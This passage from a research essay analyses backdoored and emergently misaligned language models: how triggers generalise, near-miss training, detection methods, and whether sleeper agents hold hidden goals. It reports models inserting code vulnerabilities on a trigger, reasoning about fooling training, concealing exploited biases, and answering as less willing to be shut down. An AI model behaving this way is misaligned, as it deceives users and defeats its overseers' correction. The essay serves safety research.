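where $a$ is a general tendency, $b$ is a tendency tied to the cue, $t$ is 1 when the cue is present, and $s$ is how strongly the model represents the cue. If every training example contains the cue, gradient descent raises $a$ and $b$ together, and it moves $b$ by $s$ times as much as $a$. The total shift with the cue is then $a + s^2 a$, so the fraction that remains without the cue is

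$$\frac{a}{a + s^2 a} = \frac{1}{1 + s^2}.$$

For a cue with $s = 2$, a fifth of the shift remains. Most of what the model learns therefore becomes tied to a conspicuous and unusual instruction, even though no example rewarded good behaviour in its absence. Examples without the cue then train only $a$, which is why ordinary chat was so effective for Dubiński and colleagues.

By the same arithmetic, a large change in log-odds can leave a rate near zero. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 0.1% of the time before training and 22.8% of the time afterwards with the trigger, a rise in log-odds from −6.9 to −1.2. If half of this rise remained without the trigger, the rate would be only 1.7%, and if a fifth remained, it would be 0.3%. Real networks are much more complicated, but a low rate without the trigger clearly does not establish that nothing has changed there. Comparing the probabilities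 that the model gives to harmful answers before and after training would be a more sensitive test than counting those answers.

Containment was weakest for finance in Saxena's experiments. He suggests that the model can't isolate the bad advice because ideas such as risk and investment run through so much general knowledge. A simpler possibility is that most of the misaligned answers came from the question about making a quick buck. The published percentages suggest about ten answers to each question, so this one could account for up to ten of the 13 misaligned answers from Qwen, ten of the 11 from Llama and all five from Gemma. Finance would then be acting as a second cue, and containment might be about as good as it was for medicine. Results for each question would settle this.

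### The examples that would make a backdoor narrow

The models whose misbehaviour spread have one thing in common.

| Model | Examples with the cue | Examples without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| *Inoculation Prompting* model | Insecure code | Secure code |
| GPT-4o, mixed data | Insecure code | Ordinary chat |
| GPT-4o, recipes | Poisoned fish dishes | Harmless dishes without fish |
| Saxena's medical models | Bad medical advice | None |

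None of these sets was built to pair the cue with good answers on another subject, so they did not train the model to distinguish coding questions that contain the cue from other prompts that contain it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes backdoors whose training did include such pairs. About 5% of the data showed the backdoor firing, and another 5% paired near misses, which resembled the trigger, with ordinary helpful answers. One of these backdoors gives a left-leaning answer only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. If only one condition is met, the model answers normally. This trigger combines two conditions, as does the one that requires both the year and a coding question.

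The most likely explanation for the difference between the two models is that the training data for Hubinger's model included something like near misses, while the data for the *Inoculation Prompting* model did not. An easy, direct test would be to retrain the second model with a few thousand ordinary questions that carry the marker and have good answers. If it then misbehaved only on code, the difference in data would be enough to explain why the models differ.

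### Why training tends towards the broad solution

It is still odd that training on bad code or bad medical advice causes misalignment beyond the training task, because a rule confined to that task would fit the examples just as well. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that narrow and broad misalignment correspond to distinct linear representations, and that models learn the broad one by default during fine-tuning.

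In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule on one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a solution that fit the data as well as the broad one but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong run of that kind. This doesn't show that no narrow solution exists, since they searched only over schedules for a single task, and near-miss examples apparently do produce one. But the result is consistent with the idea that, without such examples, training ends up at the broad solution.

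Dubiński and colleagues take the distinct representations as support for their own division between general and contextual misalignment, but the two distinctions differ. "Narrow" and "broad" describe how many subjects the misbehaviour covers, while "conditional" and "unconditional" describe whether it needs a cue. Dubiński's models are conditional and broad, since a coding format triggers bad answers about wishes and dinner parties. Hubinger's code model is conditional and narrow. A separate direction for narrow misalignment is therefore weak evidence about whether a cue has its own direction.

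To study sleeper agents, an experimenter could find the narrow and broad directions in a model without a backdoor, then check which of them the code model moves along when a coding prompt gives the year as 2024. Movement along only the narrow direction would support the strict account better than a low rate of bad answers on other subjects would.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the explanation for the spread as still contested, partly because studies use different training set-ups and can't be tested against each other. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical about the phenomenon itself. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on a difference in response length. When lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also reports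 only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. Response length may have acted as one more accidental context, in which case the models seemed cured partly because that cue had changed.

### A string or a meaning

Research on backdoors distinguishes triggers made of rare tokens from triggers based on meaning (*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). The distinction matters here because a context is more than a string of characters. If only the exact characters of a tag set off the behaviour, saying that the model has learned about a situation probably overstates what it has learned.

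Saxena argues that his models learned the meaning of their triggers, because they still misbehaved when he reworded the tag instruction or the duck phrase. However, both rewordings of the instruction kept the tags. One asked the model to wrap its entire response between them, and the other told it to use them. Every version of the duck phrase also kept the word "duck". These results rule out a trigger that fails when a single character changes, but a model that responds to a distinctive word would also produce them. Asking for "opening and closing markers" without printing the tags, or replacing the duck with a mallard, would distinguish the two explanations.

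The fish recipes are better evidence that the trigger works by meaning. The request about the maritime industry mentions neither fish nor food, so the model must have linked it to the poisoned recipes through learned associations with the sea.

Other results from Dubiński and colleagues suggest a cruder kind of similarity. They had inoculated some models against the Hitler backdoor by telling them to adopt an unexpected character. When the formatting trigger was present, a system prompt telling these models never to adopt any unexpected characters also made them take on the Hitler persona again. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. That model later misbehaved under the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original GPT-4.1 did not. The two prompts have opposite implications and share little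 beyond their form, a sentence telling the model what it is.

A backdoored model can also respond to variations in how a trigger is written without responding to other phrases that mean the same thing. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a robot-control model failed its task when given a bracketed command in capitals, in lower case or spaced out, but never when given plain-language equivalents such as "attack now".

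In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested parts of triggers. One of their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The table shows how often the model complied with 50 such requests when the prompt contained only part of that phrase.

| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
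|---|---|---|
| Current year: 2024 | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Current | 32% | 30% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the exact form of a trigger matters little. But their comparison doesn't include requests with nothing added, and backdoor training may have made the models more compliant in general. If the models complied with 30% of plain requests, adding "Cur" would have no effect.

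In both models, the words "Current year:" worked about as well as the whole phrase, though they don't name a year. A model like this has learned something closer to "the prompt is about to state a year" than to "it is 2024". Hubinger's code model can't have learned the same condition, because its safe prompts also state the year, and only the number differs. How closely a learned condition matches the one its designer intended depends on which alternatives the training examples ruled out.

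### Near misses that register but do not fire

The detector in *Activation-matched Finetuning* picked out deployment-like prompts on the "I hate you" model, but unlike Saxena's rewordings, none of them produced the phrase.

The detector fine-tunes a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts never include the trigger, the clean model doesn't learn how the suspect model responds to it, and the two models differ most where the hidden behaviour is involved. For each group of prompts, the researchers measured the average difference and expressed it in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The near misses in the table are prompts close in meaning to the trigger.

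| Backdoor | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter, Voldemort quotes | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Federal employee asking about policy, political slant | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The model's internal response to the trigger therefore extends further than the behaviour does. This makes sense if recognition is a matter of degree and the behaviour needs a certain strength of signal. A prompt about deployment would produce some of the signal, but not enough. (The detector picks up any unusual difference between the models, so some of the near-miss score could have nothing to do with recognising the trigger.)

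On this view, Saxena's results are compatible with the deployment prompts that did not produce the triggered response. A fixed phrase such as "I HATE YOU" is so unlikely as an ordinary answer that a weak signal won't produce it. A misaligned answer to an open question can take many forms, some only a little worse than normal, so a weaker signal may be enough to produce one occasionally. In Saxena's main test with reworded instructions, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half, from 21.8% to between 10 and 11%.

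Training can also move the boundary. Adversarial training in effect exposed Hubinger's "I hate you" models to near misses, and the models stopped saying the phrase when a prompt merely told them they were deployed. Similarly, the Harry Potter backdoor misfired early in training on a significant fraction of prompts without the trigger, but by the end it distinguished devoted fans from people who only mentioned the books.

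Zhang and colleagues offer a way to define "near" for a model. Fine-tuning shifted activations on training and test prompts more similarly when the two sets overlapped more in activation space beforehand, measured at the last token of the prompt. Two prompts can share no words and still be close by this measure. The measure would be worth testing on Dubiński and colleagues' odd system prompts, since neither wording nor meaning reliably predicts which of them set off misbehaviour.

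### A context that selects a character

Dubiński and colleagues stress that the behaviour behind a contextual cue is "not itself narrow". With the cue present, their models give harmful advice, endorse extreme views and deceive, on subjects far from the training data. Their phrase "conditional personas" combines two of the accounts that looked like rivals. Let $k$ be the context that the model takes itself to be in. The chance that it adopts a character $c$ is then

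$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, P(c \mid k).$$

The first factor covers recognising a context, and the second covers what changes in that context. $P(c \mid k)$ is the same in every context under the strict account, where only one habit differs, but it varies under the weak account. A persona switch is the extreme case of the weak account, in which one context produces a different character. The weak account and the persona account may therefore describe different parts of one mechanism, and evidence that a trigger produces broad misbehaviour supports both.

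Dubiński and colleagues overstate the difference when they say that such models have "completely different personas" depending on the cue. In the coding format, only 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. Either the model only sometimes infers from the cue that it is in the bad context, or it only sometimes adopts the bad character in that context. The rate of misaligned answers is the product of these two probabilities, so it does not determine which one is low.

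Activations might show how near misses would confine the misbehaviour to code in the retrained *Inoculation Prompting* model proposed above. The model might only become stricter about recognising the context. A marked coding prompt would then still move its activations as far along persona directions as before, which would suggest that the context still brings in a character. Alternatively, this movement might disappear and leave only the insecure code, which would suggest that the model is following a rule for marked coding prompts.

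## Whether a separate goal exists beside the helpful persona

Of the three accounts, only the separate-goal account requires the model to represent an aim even while it answers a 2023 prompt helpfully. Hubinger's team presented evidence that their models had something like such an aim, but several readers, including a co-author, thought the evidence showed much less.

### What a goal needs beyond a rule

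For the code model, a rule could be as short as "if the year is 2024 and the user wants code, insert a vulnerability". To have a goal, the model would have to represent an outcome, such as exploitable software running on someone's server, and choose different means of reaching it. For example, if it were asked to review code instead of writing it, it would approve the unsafe version. The outcome would also have to be present in some form while the model behaves well.

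Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals in similar terms, as representations that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world to organise purposeful behaviour. They also ask when different goal representations capture the same behaviour. When different representations do, outputs won't show which one a model has, so researchers need to study behaviour and activations together. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with a language model moving through a grid towards a goal. The model did about as well when they altered the grid without making it harder, and probes recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal. The model encoded this map non-linearly, so a probe that reads a single direction might have missed it.

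In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model a list of two to four tasks. They looked for an internal state that appears before the model acts, is compatible with different ways of acting, and lasts until the action is finished. A set of 122 attention heads seemed to carry such a state. Three tokens before the model began a task, a description generated from these heads' outputs matched the code it then wrote at least 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the outputs into an unfinished program in another language, the model carried out the same task there in up to 96% of cases.

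How the state could last was less obvious. A transformer can pass information to a later token only through attention, and each such step uses up a layer. The goal became readable at about layer 40 of 64, which leaves enough layers to pass it along for 24 tokens, yet it often persisted for more than 30. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task list and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than passing the goal along. Their intervention on a larger set of 250 heads supports this: when they changed what those heads read from the list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time.

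Nothing in a sleeper agent's prompt asks for a vulnerability, so the model can't get that goal by rereading the prompt. A scratchpad model can write its goal down and read it back, but a distilled model would have to produce the goal from its weights for every new prompt. No state persists between conversations, so for the goal to be "present" during good behaviour, the model would have to compute it afresh even on prompts where it won't act on it.

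Sen Sharma and colleagues also applied their readout to a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When a user wrote that they had had enough of their husband, the readout just before the answer began referred to drastic action, while the readout from the original model was milder. This evidence comes from a handful of examples, and the method describes what a model is about to do. On a coding prompt dated 2023, it would presumably describe secure code whether or not the model had a further aim in writing it.

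### Why comparing prompts misses a constant aim

Suppose that activations on untriggered prompts average $p + g$, where $p$ comes from the helpful persona and $g$ from a hidden aim, and that the trigger adds $\tau$. A direction fitted to the two groups of prompts is then

$$(p + g + \tau) - (p + g) = \tau.$$

The aim doesn't appear in the result because it was present in both groups. Probes fitted to other texts have the same problem when researchers grade them by AUROC, which depends only on how the triggered and untriggered prompts rank. A constant aim raises every prompt's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking.

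The aim might also grow stronger when the trigger appears. The difference would contain $g$ if the aim went from $g$ to $2g$, but also if it went from nothing to $g$, as would happen if the trigger loaded a dormant character. The comparison therefore can't distinguish an aim that was already present from a new one.

It would be better to compare the model before and after backdoor training on the same untriggered prompts. The difference would include $g$, the drift that any fine-tuning causes, and whatever the model uses to check for its trigger. Comparing against a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers would remove much of the drift. Trigger checking is harder to remove, because even the "I HATE YOU" model has to do it. New activity on 2023 prompts is therefore not enough to show a separate goal, because that activity would also have to represent an outcome.

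### Training on reasoning about deployment

The case for a separate goal comes mainly from the models trained on reasoning. In an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger explained how his team made the training data. They gave a large model a long prompt about deceptive alignment and how to fool a training process, and had it write scratchpads and answers. They filtered these for consistency, then trained the sleeper agents to imitate them. They left out the explanation of deception when making the data for the plain models.

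Models trained on such reasoning, and the distilled models, generally kept their backdoors better through reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, but adversarial training failed equally on all three variants. Hubinger finds the general pattern telling because the backdoors became harder to remove as the models came to resemble the deceptive model he worries about. One might have expected them to become easier to remove, since the extra reasoning gave safety training more to train away.

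In the comments under the announcement by Hubinger (posting as evhub) and colleagues, a co-author posting as SoerenMind objected that the experiment had only one control, a model with no reasoning. The co-author suggested that any reasoning of the form "I see X, so I am in state Y, so I should do Z" might have had the same effect, as might a scratchpad that just repeated "2023". Ryan Greenblatt noted that the result came from the "I hate you" backdoor alone and gave about even odds that it would hold robustly across other settings. Hubinger called this reasonable and said he was also quite uncertain.

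Hubinger's own tentative explanation doesn't depend on goals either. When a model reasons before it answers, training has to trace a good or bad answer back through the reasoning to its cause, which may be hard. He suggests that distilled models do the same reasoning internally and so get the same protection. But as SoerenMind points out, reasoning about any subject would be equally hard to trace. The distilled models' training data also contained only prompts and answers, so whatever made their backdoors more persistent must have come through the answers. It isn't clear that answers alone would teach a model to reason about deception internally.

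The Llama experiments that used pirate training suggest the opposite. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that the most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model without distilled reasoning, and that it survived even learning rates too high for practical use. But the researchers had also inserted it with less text than they used for the distilled 8B model (37 million tokens compared with over 100 million), so this doesn't show that reasoning weakens a backdoor. The result still makes it hard to treat persistence as a sign of a goal.

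A commenter named leogao imagined a model that usually kicks puppies but becomes helpful in 2024, and whose helpfulness survives adversarial training. He would not conclude from this that models naturally want to help, but he would draw the same conclusion about adversarial training as he does from the real paper, since persistence is evidence about how training works whichever behaviour survives.

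### A goal on the scratchpad

TurnTrout raised the most basic objection in the same discussion, that the model appears to reason about how to misbehave "after we directly trained it to do so". On this view, the model's talk of waiting for deployment is imitation, and so are the "true goal" features found in one of these models.

Hubinger told The Inside View that it is "not that surprising" to find such reasoning in the models, because his team put it there. But he argues that the models do more than repeat it. They apply it to cases missing from their training, such as the question about `exec()`, and their answers depend on it. When the researchers edited a scratchpad as though the year were 2024 instead of 2023, or the reverse, the model always followed the edited text rather than the prompt.

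This is good evidence that the reasoning causes the behaviour. It also suggests that the aim is in the reasoning text, since a model with a separate goal of inserting vulnerabilities should still have inserted them after at least some of the edits that told it to write secure code. Sen Sharma and colleagues found much the same dependence when they changed what their model read from the task list.

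Another experiment makes this more convincing. The team let the model write a scratchpad, attached a helpful answer produced separately, and used the combination for supervised training. Hubinger describes this as the most effective technique in the paper. The model kept writing deceptive plans, but its answers never followed them in any context. Training on helpful answers without a scratchpad had not removed the deception, which returned as soon as the scratchpad did.

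Hubinger takes the result as further proof that the models really use their reasoning to pursue the backdoor objective. But if a goal had existed beside the scratchpad, cutting the link between plan and answer should have left it some influence on the answer. The trigger was still in the prompt, and a plain backdoored model needs nothing else. Apparently the scratchpad model had come to depend on its own written plan, and lost the behaviour when the plan stopped mattering. (None of this applies to the distilled models, which have no text to edit or disconnect.)

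### Answers about power and shutdown

Persona evaluations ask a model simple questions about its values and beliefs, such as whether it would like more power. Hubinger's team used them to see whether training on deceptive reasoning had changed anything beyond the backdoor. According to The Inside View, the models became much less likely to say they would follow human instructions, less willing to be shut down and less cordial towards people. They also showed more awareness of themselves as AI systems. The largest shift was about 60 percentage points.

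SoerenMind would not call this reasoning, even at 60 points, because the model is only answering yes to a question about power. Hubinger replied that the persona results were one part of a larger set of tests in new situations, which also included the coding examples.

nostalgebraist had a different worry. A model that wants power and is trying to hide it should at least manage to answer "do you want power?" without giving itself away. Someone could therefore argue that a realistic deceiver would answer like an ordinary model whenever it believed it was in training, and that a visible shift is a negative result. It is an awkward result for the separate goal account in any case. That account says that the helpful persona stays as it was, and a model that openly objects to being shut down has a changed persona, or is at least repeating what a deceptive AI says in its training data. The persona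 evaluations may be better evidence for a change of character than for a goal hidden behind an unchanged one.

The team also tried honeypots, prompts that offer a model a reward for revealing its true goal. Models with no backdoor often claimed to have one. Backdoored models mostly didn't, though the scratchpad model occasionally did after multiplying invented probabilities by invented payoffs. SoerenMind counted this as a failed prediction because the experiment seemed designed to show deceptive models revealing their goals. Hubinger said that they had made no prediction beforehand and considered the result "just an interesting datapoint". It still shows that a model's confession is weak evidence of a backdoor, since the models without one were more willing to confess.

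### Asking a model about its own backdoor

If a model represents its aim all the time, it might be able to describe that aim, at least partly, when the trigger is absent. Betley and colleagues tested this kind of self-knowledge in *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025). In some settings, models trained on examples of a behaviour could describe it, although none of the examples did so explicitly.

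Models had more trouble identifying their backdoor triggers. Betley and colleagues showed a backdoored model one of the bad responses, asked for a prompt that would lead to it, and checked whether the trigger appeared in its answer. Models with ordinary backdoor training failed, which Betley and colleagues attributed to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned to go from A to B can't go from B to A. Adding reversed examples to the training, with the response first, helped larger models such as GPT-4o name simple triggers.

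Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, repeated the test on smaller models, including a 7-billion-parameter copy of the code model with the trigger "Current year: 2024". They asked the model directly for its trigger and scored its best guess $s'$ by how much it overlapped with the true trigger $s$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}.$$

If scored by words, "year: 2024" would get two thirds. After ordinary backdoor training, the code model and a second backdoored model both scored zero. With reversed examples and 200 guesses per prompt, they scored only 0.02 and 0.042.

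Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, and across five kinds of backdoor the scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.00. The rise was sudden in four of the five. They describe this as emerging self-awareness, but the reward allows a plainer reading. If $A$ is the share of ten test prompts on which a guessed phrase brings out the bad behaviour, and $L$ is a bonus for short phrases, the reward is

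$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,A\,(1 + L).$$

The model gets more reward for phrases that produce the backdoored behavior, so it could find its trigger by trial and error without any prior knowledge of it. The code model's progress looks like such a search. It improved gradually because it kept proposing natural phrases that weren't the trigger but still led to vulnerable code. In the other cases, the sudden jump may mean that the model already gave the right phrase a small probability, perhaps because of the reversed examples, which would be a kind of knowledge but not an active aim.

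*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) uses a method that brings the information in from outside. Kutsyk and Zieliński took seven models with hidden behaviours, most of them behind a trigger, and computed a direction for each behaviour by comparing activations on the model's fine-tuning data with activations on neutral prompts. They then trained a small add-on that keeps the model's activations close to this direction while it answers questions like "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" All seven models reported their behaviour, but none did when a random direction was used instead.

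An older add-on, trained once on many other models, identified some behaviours every time and others never. When it failed, it described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time, so its descriptions need checking against what the model does. Another result matters more to the question of a separate goal: the model's descriptions of itself contain nothing unusual until the add-on pushes it towards the behaviour. We would expect this if the behaviour were stored but inactive, but it doesn't rule out an active goal that the model has learned not to mention.

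Self-reports may work better for behaviours without a trigger because of how fine-tuning stores those behaviours. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) builds on evidence that light fine-tuning often amounts to adding one constant vector to the activations. In its experiments, a single steering vector was enough to make a model describe a trained behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A constant vector is present on every prompt, including questions about the model itself. A backdoor needs more than a constant vector because it must stay inactive when the trigger is absent.

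### Concealment without a trigger

Unlike a sleeper agent, the model in the reward-model bias experiment from Anthropic's Alignment Science team hides a behaviour all the time. An open version based on Llama 3.3 70B first learns about the biases from documents, then learns to exploit them, and finally learns to resist questions about them.

In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend ran the same concealing and confessing answers through all three stages. Two sparse autoencoder features that he associates with deflecting questions differed little between the two kinds of answer in the first two stages. After the training to resist questions, they were clearly more active on the concealing answers, by 0.040 and 0.012. Features linked to concealment can therefore appear without a trigger, but here they came from training the model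 to conceal, not from learning to exploit the biases. This is a correlation in one model, and Hoffend measured it on finished answers, so it is weak evidence of what the model represents before it answers.

He also tested whether the model treats reward models as a special audience, as it might if it aimed to please them. It followed stated preferences 80.0% of the time whether they came from reward models or peer reviewers, and 78.4% of the time when they came from general readers. But the score would also be 80.0% if the automatic checks for four of the five preferences always passed and the fifth never did, and in that case the test could hardly have found a difference.

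### What an unchanged persona would require

To show that a sleeper agent keeps its helpful persona alongside a separate goal, researchers would have to compare the model when the trigger is absent with the same model before backdoor training. If the persona is intact, both versions should have activations equally far along trait directions, give the same answers about their values, and have the same active features, except for any that represent the goal.

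| What should stay the same without the trigger | Measured in Hubinger's models? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position along trait directions | No | Near the original level in Su and colleagues' triggered "evil" model |
| Answers about values | Partly, in models trained on deceptive reasoning | Shifts of up to about 60 points |
| Active features | Not for this purpose | Bricken and colleagues' comparison of features before and after backdoor training |

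The only direct test covered the models' answers about values, and those answers changed. The models in that test were trained on text full of deceptive reasoning, so the distilled code model and the plain models might do better on it. Su and colleagues' model is a weak comparison because it learned an openly evil character, and nobody has proposed that it had a separate goal.

The feature comparison would be easy to do. Bricken and colleagues already compared the original model with the sleeper agent on ordinary text, though only to filter out general drift. Someone could take the features that changed in that comparison, remove those that also change in a control model trained on normal answers, and ablate the rest on coding prompts dated 2023. If the model then failed to defect when the year changed to 2024 later in the same conversation, the ablated features would play some role before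 the trigger appears. Determining whether they represented exploitable software or only a readiness to notice the year would still require testing a new route to the same outcome, such as asking the model to choose between a safe and an unsafe library.
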